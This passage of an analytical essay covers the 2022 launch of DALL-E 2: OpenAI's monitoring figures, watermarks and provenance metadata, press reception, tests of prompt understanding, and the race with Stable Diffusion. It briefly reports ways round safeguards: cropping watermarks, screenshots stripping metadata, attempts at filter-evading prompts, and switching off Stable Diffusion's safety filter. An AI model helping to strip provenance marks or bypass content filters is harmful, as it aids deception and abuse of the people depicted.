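The ban on public figures lasted longer. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's policy for the image generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI no longer blocked all pictures of adult public figures, though those figures could opt out. It wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses, some of which its 2022 rules had expressly forbidden.

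### Monitoring and the figures of 18 May

OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations that got past the filters. In her update of 18 May, Jang reported that the company had flagged as possible violations less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

Jang did not say how many images users had downloaded or shared. They had made about 3 million by then, and assuming that they had downloaded or shared every one gives an upper limit:

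3,000,000 × 0.0005 = 1,500 flagged images

1,500 × 0.3 = 450 confirmed violations

The real numbers were probably much lower. Only about 400 people had access, so OpenAI would have lost most of its users over 450 violations unless a few people committed nearly all of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* treated the 0.05% as a share of all generated images, which makes the check sound more thorough than it was. Jang's figure excludes images that users viewed but never saved and prompts that the filter refused.

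About seven in ten flags were false alarms, which may be acceptable if reviewers have only a few hundred images to look at. But the figures don't measure how many violations OpenAI missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check a random sample of unflagged images, and Jang reported no such check. If a sample of 10,000 contained ten violations, that rate would mean about 3,000 undetected violations among 3 million images, more than six times the highest possible number of confirmed ones.

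Some violations are also hard to recognise from the picture alone. The Decoder gave the example of a photorealistic image of fictional children in a war zone, which would probably have counted as deception under the policy. Whether such a picture deceives anyone depends largely on the caption people share it with, which a reviewer at OpenAI might never see.

The low rate was also a poor guide to what the general public would do, because OpenAI had picked the first users and they knew it was watching them.

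### The watermark and later labels

DALL-E 2 automatically put a visible watermark in the corner of every image. Anyone who recognised it could tell that the picture came from an AI system. But users could crop it out, as Smithsonian Magazine noted, citing The Verge. This made the watermark less useful against people who wanted to deceive others, and a picture without one could still have come from DALL-E 2.

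OpenAI later added provenance metadata, which records inside the image file where the picture came from. The metadata uses a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The technology news site BGR reported that images from ChatGPT and DALL-E would carry this metadata and a visible "CR" mark in the top left corner. Cropping the picture does not necessarily remove the metadata, but OpenAI warned that taking a screenshot can, and that most social media platforms strip it from uploads.

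In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, OpenAI said that metadata is of little use to viewers unless their browser or platform supports the standard, and few did. It also considered cryptographic watermarks, but judged that a determined person could evade them fairly easily. OpenAI then turned to a classifier that estimates from the image itself whether DALL-E 3 made it. The classifier still works after simple changes such as a screenshot, because it does not depend on a removable label.

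## How the press and critics received the launch

The first reports on DALL-E 2 were enthusiastic and relied heavily on OpenAI for demonstrations, interviews and pictures. Some critics worried about disinformation, bias and a race between developers, while others thought OpenAI was being too cautious.

### What reporters saw

Smithsonian magazine's *What Do WALL-E and Salvador Dalí Have in Common?* describes a session in which Cade Metz of The New York Times watched Alex Nichol use the system. A request for a teapot shaped like an avocado produced ten pictures, some with the stone and some without. Nichol then typed "put the Eiffel Tower on the moon", and the system drew the moon in the sky above the tower. It included both things but got the relation between them wrong, as it did with the red and blue cubes.

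Kahn interviewed Nichol and Sutskever for Fortune, which said in its headline that OpenAI had "just revolutionized digital image making". He also listed more faults than most reporters did. Besides confusing the cubes, the system sometimes lost detail in complex scenes, got shadows slightly wrong or let the edges of two objects run together. The problems with cubes and missing detail are also in the paper, so at least part of the list probably came from OpenAI.

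Kahn, citing the company's tests, wrote that a misleading label on an apple no longer fooled the system. This was true of the label "pizza" but not of "iPod". Ramesh and colleagues claimed only that their version of CLIP was "slightly less susceptible" to the pizza label than earlier models, so the article overstated a small improvement.

Engadget based its explanation of the first DALL-E on OpenAI's 2021 announcement and took its Dhariwal quote from The Verge. It mentioned no failures of the new model and joked about the pictures the rules would prevent. Smithsonian magazine also relied on The Verge, where Adi Robertson had described the editing features. Several articles therefore drew on a few conversations with OpenAI staff.

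The art magazine Hyperallergic chose some prompts, which OpenAI ran for it. Its article *“DALL-E,” the New AI Artist Who Can Draw Anything* includes a tapestry-style picture of a unicorn practising karate. The system's pictures only partly matched two other prompts, for Munch's *The Scream* on a roller coaster and for a pin popping a Jeff Koons balloon dog in outer space. The magazine found those pictures "pretty satisfying nonetheless".

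Vox called the system delightful and credited it with "arguably, real creativity", but spent most of its article on the risks. The article's pictures of male lawyers and female flight attendants came from OpenAI's Risks and Limitations document. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, though this meant that even the critical coverage was largely about flaws the company had already found.

OpenAI's engineers and Altman shared the model's most impressive pictures on Twitter, in what TechTalks' *DALL-E 2, the future of AI research, and OpenAI's business model* (2022) called a social media campaign. These pictures show the system at its best, but not how many attempts it takes to get there. The gallery near the start of the DALL-E 2 paper is also a selection, according to its caption.

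By June a reporter at Platformer could use the system directly and was, if anything, more impressed. DALL-E 2 produced ten pictures in about 15 seconds, and nearly every set made the reporter swear and laugh. Asked for a cinnamon bun with googly eyes, it made the eyes out of plastic, gaps in the frosting or tiny cinnamon rolls. These were easy tests, though, because there are many good ways to draw a bulldog dressed as a wizard and the reporter was happy to be surprised.

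### Whether it understood the prompts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the claims made for deep learning, ran a harder test with Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, 2022) covers 14 deliberately difficult prompts, with ten images for each. One prompt described a red basketball decorated with flowers in front of a blue one with a similar pattern. Five of the prompts produced at least one entirely correct image, and none produced ten.

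How bad this is depends on the use. An illustrator can throw away nine pictures and keep the tenth, but a system that must follow an instruction the first time would be unreliable at this rate. Davis later made a similar distinction.

In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus objected to what OpenAI and the press had concluded from the pictures. MIT Technology Review had called the horse-riding astronaut a milestone in AI's journey to "make sense of the world", and Dhariwal had told the magazine that models like DALL-E 2 were a crucial step towards AGI. Marcus's main evidence came from Imagen, a text-to-image model that Google announced in May. It could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut.

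Some researchers suggested that Imagen had learned that horses don't ride people, or that its training data caused the error. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got the right picture by rewording the request. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene but had not understood the sentence. If so, its success with the astronaut on the horse might also have come from something closer to matching keywords.

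Neyshabur's picture shows that Imagen could draw the scene. The model may still have favoured likely scenes, since more explicit wording could overcome such a preference. Either way, it failed to follow a plain sentence, which is a good reason to doubt the larger claims about understanding. Marcus acknowledged that this was not a proper experiment, because Google had not let him try Imagen and he had to use examples others had published.

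### Disinformation

The New York Times quoted two computer scientists, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who feared that such systems would spread disinformation. The NPR story on Michigan Public later gave examples of what people might fabricate, such as scenes from the war in Ukraine or natural disasters that never happened. OpenAI answered that it limited who could use DALL-E 2 and what they could make with it.

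The content restrictions seem to have worked fairly well for DALL-E 2 itself. Some of the best evidence comes from Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, who criticised the launch in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that they knew of no clear case of anyone getting the system to produce particularly offensive content. They had seen Reddit posts by people who tried prompts like "transparent swimsuit", failed, and often lost their accounts. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns pornography, which is much easier for a filter to recognise than a convincing picture of a flood that never happened.

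Hyperallergic doubted that the rules would work if OpenAI opened the system to the public. One rule required users to disclose that their images were AI-generated, but OpenAI could hardly check this once users had downloaded them.

OpenAI's limits also did not apply to other companies' systems. The Platformer reporter trusted OpenAI to enforce its policies but expected similar tools to appear with an "anything-goes approach to content moderation". In August, the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that people could run on their own computers. Casper and colleagues reported that people were already using it to make realistic pornography, and that Reddit had banned several forums under its rules against sharing intimate images without consent.

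The misuse that Casper and colleagues documented was mainly sexual rather than political. They cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them showing women. Fortune and Vox had mentioned pornography only briefly at the launch.

### Releasing a model with known biases

Vox asked why OpenAI would release a model that it knew to be biased. Brundage said that no one in the industry had a foolproof solution to bias, so a large part of the work was being open with users about the remaining limitations. He also argued that a limited group of users would reveal problems that researchers could not predict.

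The second answer justifies a trial to find unknown problems, but Vox was asking about known ones. It cited experts who wanted developers to wait while research on AI ethics caught up. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field did not even have standard measures of bias. Without those, neither companies nor outsiders can easily show whether a model is fair enough to release.

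OpenAI did learn some things from the preview, as Brundage had promised. Jang reported in May that OpenAI had improved its text filters during the first six weeks. When OpenAI began diversifying pictures of people in July, it credited early users with flagging problems during the preview.

The July change addressed a bias that OpenAI had already described on launch day. Its staff could have measured that bias without admitting any users, by entering "firefighter" and counting the men in the resulting pictures. Outside users may have shown the company which prompts mattered to them and whether the new pictures looked better. That is a better reason for a small trial than for the pace of the later expansion.

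### The race with competitors

Vox also objected that the launch would push competitors to release their own models sooner. OpenAI had conceded part of this in the Risks and Limitations document. Vox quoted the document's warning that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more.

Brundage told Vox that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release the system because rivals were catching up. If competitors were already close, there was a limit to how much the launch could have sped them up. But the remark also shows that competition was affecting OpenAI's decisions. A rival could give the same reason for its next release, and each company would then be responding to pressure that it helped to create.

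Vox rejected the idea that there was no point in holding back because someone else would build the technology anyway. It called for changing the incentives and took its proposals from a paper by the AI company Anthropic. The largest AI experiments needed more than 300,000 times as much computing power as a decade earlier, which had moved much of the research from universities to industry. Governments could give academics cheap computing power through national research clouds, so that people with less reason to commercialise models quickly could also study them. The paper also recommended voluntary standards that governments could later turn into law.

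These proposals might have helped with future models, but they could not have affected OpenAI's decision in the spring of 2022. Its practical choices were to delay, reveal less about the method, or accept some acceleration. It limited access to the model but published the paper.

### Too closed or too strict

Other people thought OpenAI was sharing too little. The TechTalks article, in a passage reproduced on downes.ca, says the company had been reluctant to release its models since GPT-2, an earlier text-writing model, and that this had drawn criticism from "some renowned figures in the field". As with GPT-3, OpenAI did not release DALL-E 2's code or parameters.

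Closed models make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims, as Marcus found with Imagen. The DALL-E 2 preview was less restrictive, since the test with the basketballs went ahead within three weeks of the launch. But researchers who ran prompts through OpenAI's interface could not inspect the training data or modify the model, and they could not be sure whether a result came from the model or from the filters around it.

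The filters also annoyed people who had no harmful purpose. Platformer found that the word "shooting" was blocked. This presumably stopped some violent pictures, but the word also has harmless uses, as in shooting a basketball, shooting a photograph or a shooting star. OpenAI defended such blunt rules by saying it was still learning how people would use the system and could relax them later. It did relax some, including those on faces.

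The critics made incompatible demands. OpenAI could not give researchers the whole model, as the advocates of openness wanted, and still enforce the content policy, because people with the parameters can run it without the company's filters.

### From "not a product" to a paid service

Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, told The New York Times in April, "This is not a product." That was accurate at the time, and OpenAI did not hide its longer-term intentions. Smithsonian magazine, citing the Times, reported that the company planned to eventually offer the technology to graphic designers and other creative workers. OpenAI was charging for DALL-E 2 by late July, fifteen weeks later, which was sooner than most readers would have guessed.

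OpenAI said better safety systems allowed it to end the waitlist in September. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, thought competition from more accessible models was also a reason. VentureBeat pointed out that Midjourney, another image generator, had opened its beta in mid-July and that Stable Diffusion had followed in August. Both explanations may be right, since better filters made it safer to admit everyone, and competition may explain why OpenAI did so only five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out.

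### Imitation and cause

Before DALL-E 2 launched, Boris Dayma, an independent developer, had built DALL-E Mini, a simpler imitation of the first DALL-E. It became popular in June 2022, when its pictures spread widely online, and DALL-E 2 may have contributed to the renewed interest. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that DALL-E Mini's success, despite its much lower quality, showed that people wanted to use such models themselves.

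Stability AI released Stable Diffusion first to researchers and then, on 22 August, to everyone. The model resembled DALL-E, but Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download it.

Casper and colleagues argue that OpenAI shares responsibility for this. They say DALL-E 2 proved that such a model was possible and the paper gave away many of the details, which made it easier for others to raise money for similar models and build them. They also say Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration. The waitlist and the content policy did not apply to Stability AI, which never needed access to DALL-E 2, or to the people who used Stable Diffusion.

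Stable Diffusion's core design came from earlier work by its project leaders, Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, on latent diffusion, which saves computing power by removing noise from a compressed version of the image. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, they combined this work with insights from DALL-E 2, Imagen, the developer Katherine Crowson and "many others".

DALL-E 2 also drew on the research behind Stable Diffusion. Ramesh and colleagues followed a paper by Rombach and colleagues when they trained DALL-E 2's upsamplers on small crops of images. Both teams were drawing on the same published research, so "copycat" is a misleading description of Stable Diffusion. Google's announcement of Imagen in May, a few weeks after DALL-E 2's launch, also suggests that others were already close to building a similar model, since that is very little time to build one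 from scratch.

A commenter on the forum objected that if OpenAI had not built DALL-E 2, someone else would have built something like it. Casper and colleagues agreed that image generators capable of offensive content were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". They argued that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time. They also complained that OpenAI's risk report had barely discussed copycats. They seem to have overlooked the passage about investment that Vox quoted, though it was a one-sentence warning with little analysis.

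The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on 4,000 specialised chips in roughly the month before announcing it, well after the DALL-E 2 launch, and acknowledged learning from that launch. This supports a causal link, and the launch may have persuaded the company to spend more or move faster. However, latent diffusion already existed and the company dated from 2020. None of this shows when Stability AI would have released a model if OpenAI had not announced DALL-E 2, so the launch may have brought Stable Diffusion forward by months or hardly at all.

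Less than five months after OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 with restricted access, people could download a comparable model from Stability AI and switch off its safety filter. Stability AI had planned to make researchers apply for access at first, but someone leaked the model's parameters a few days before the public release. Other commenters on the forum compared image generators to cameras and Photoshop, and one suggested regulating harmful uses instead of the technology. Casper and colleagues also wanted better remedies for victims, but argued that these usually come after the harm. They added that the few companies able to develop such models first are easier to regulate than everyone who later copies them.
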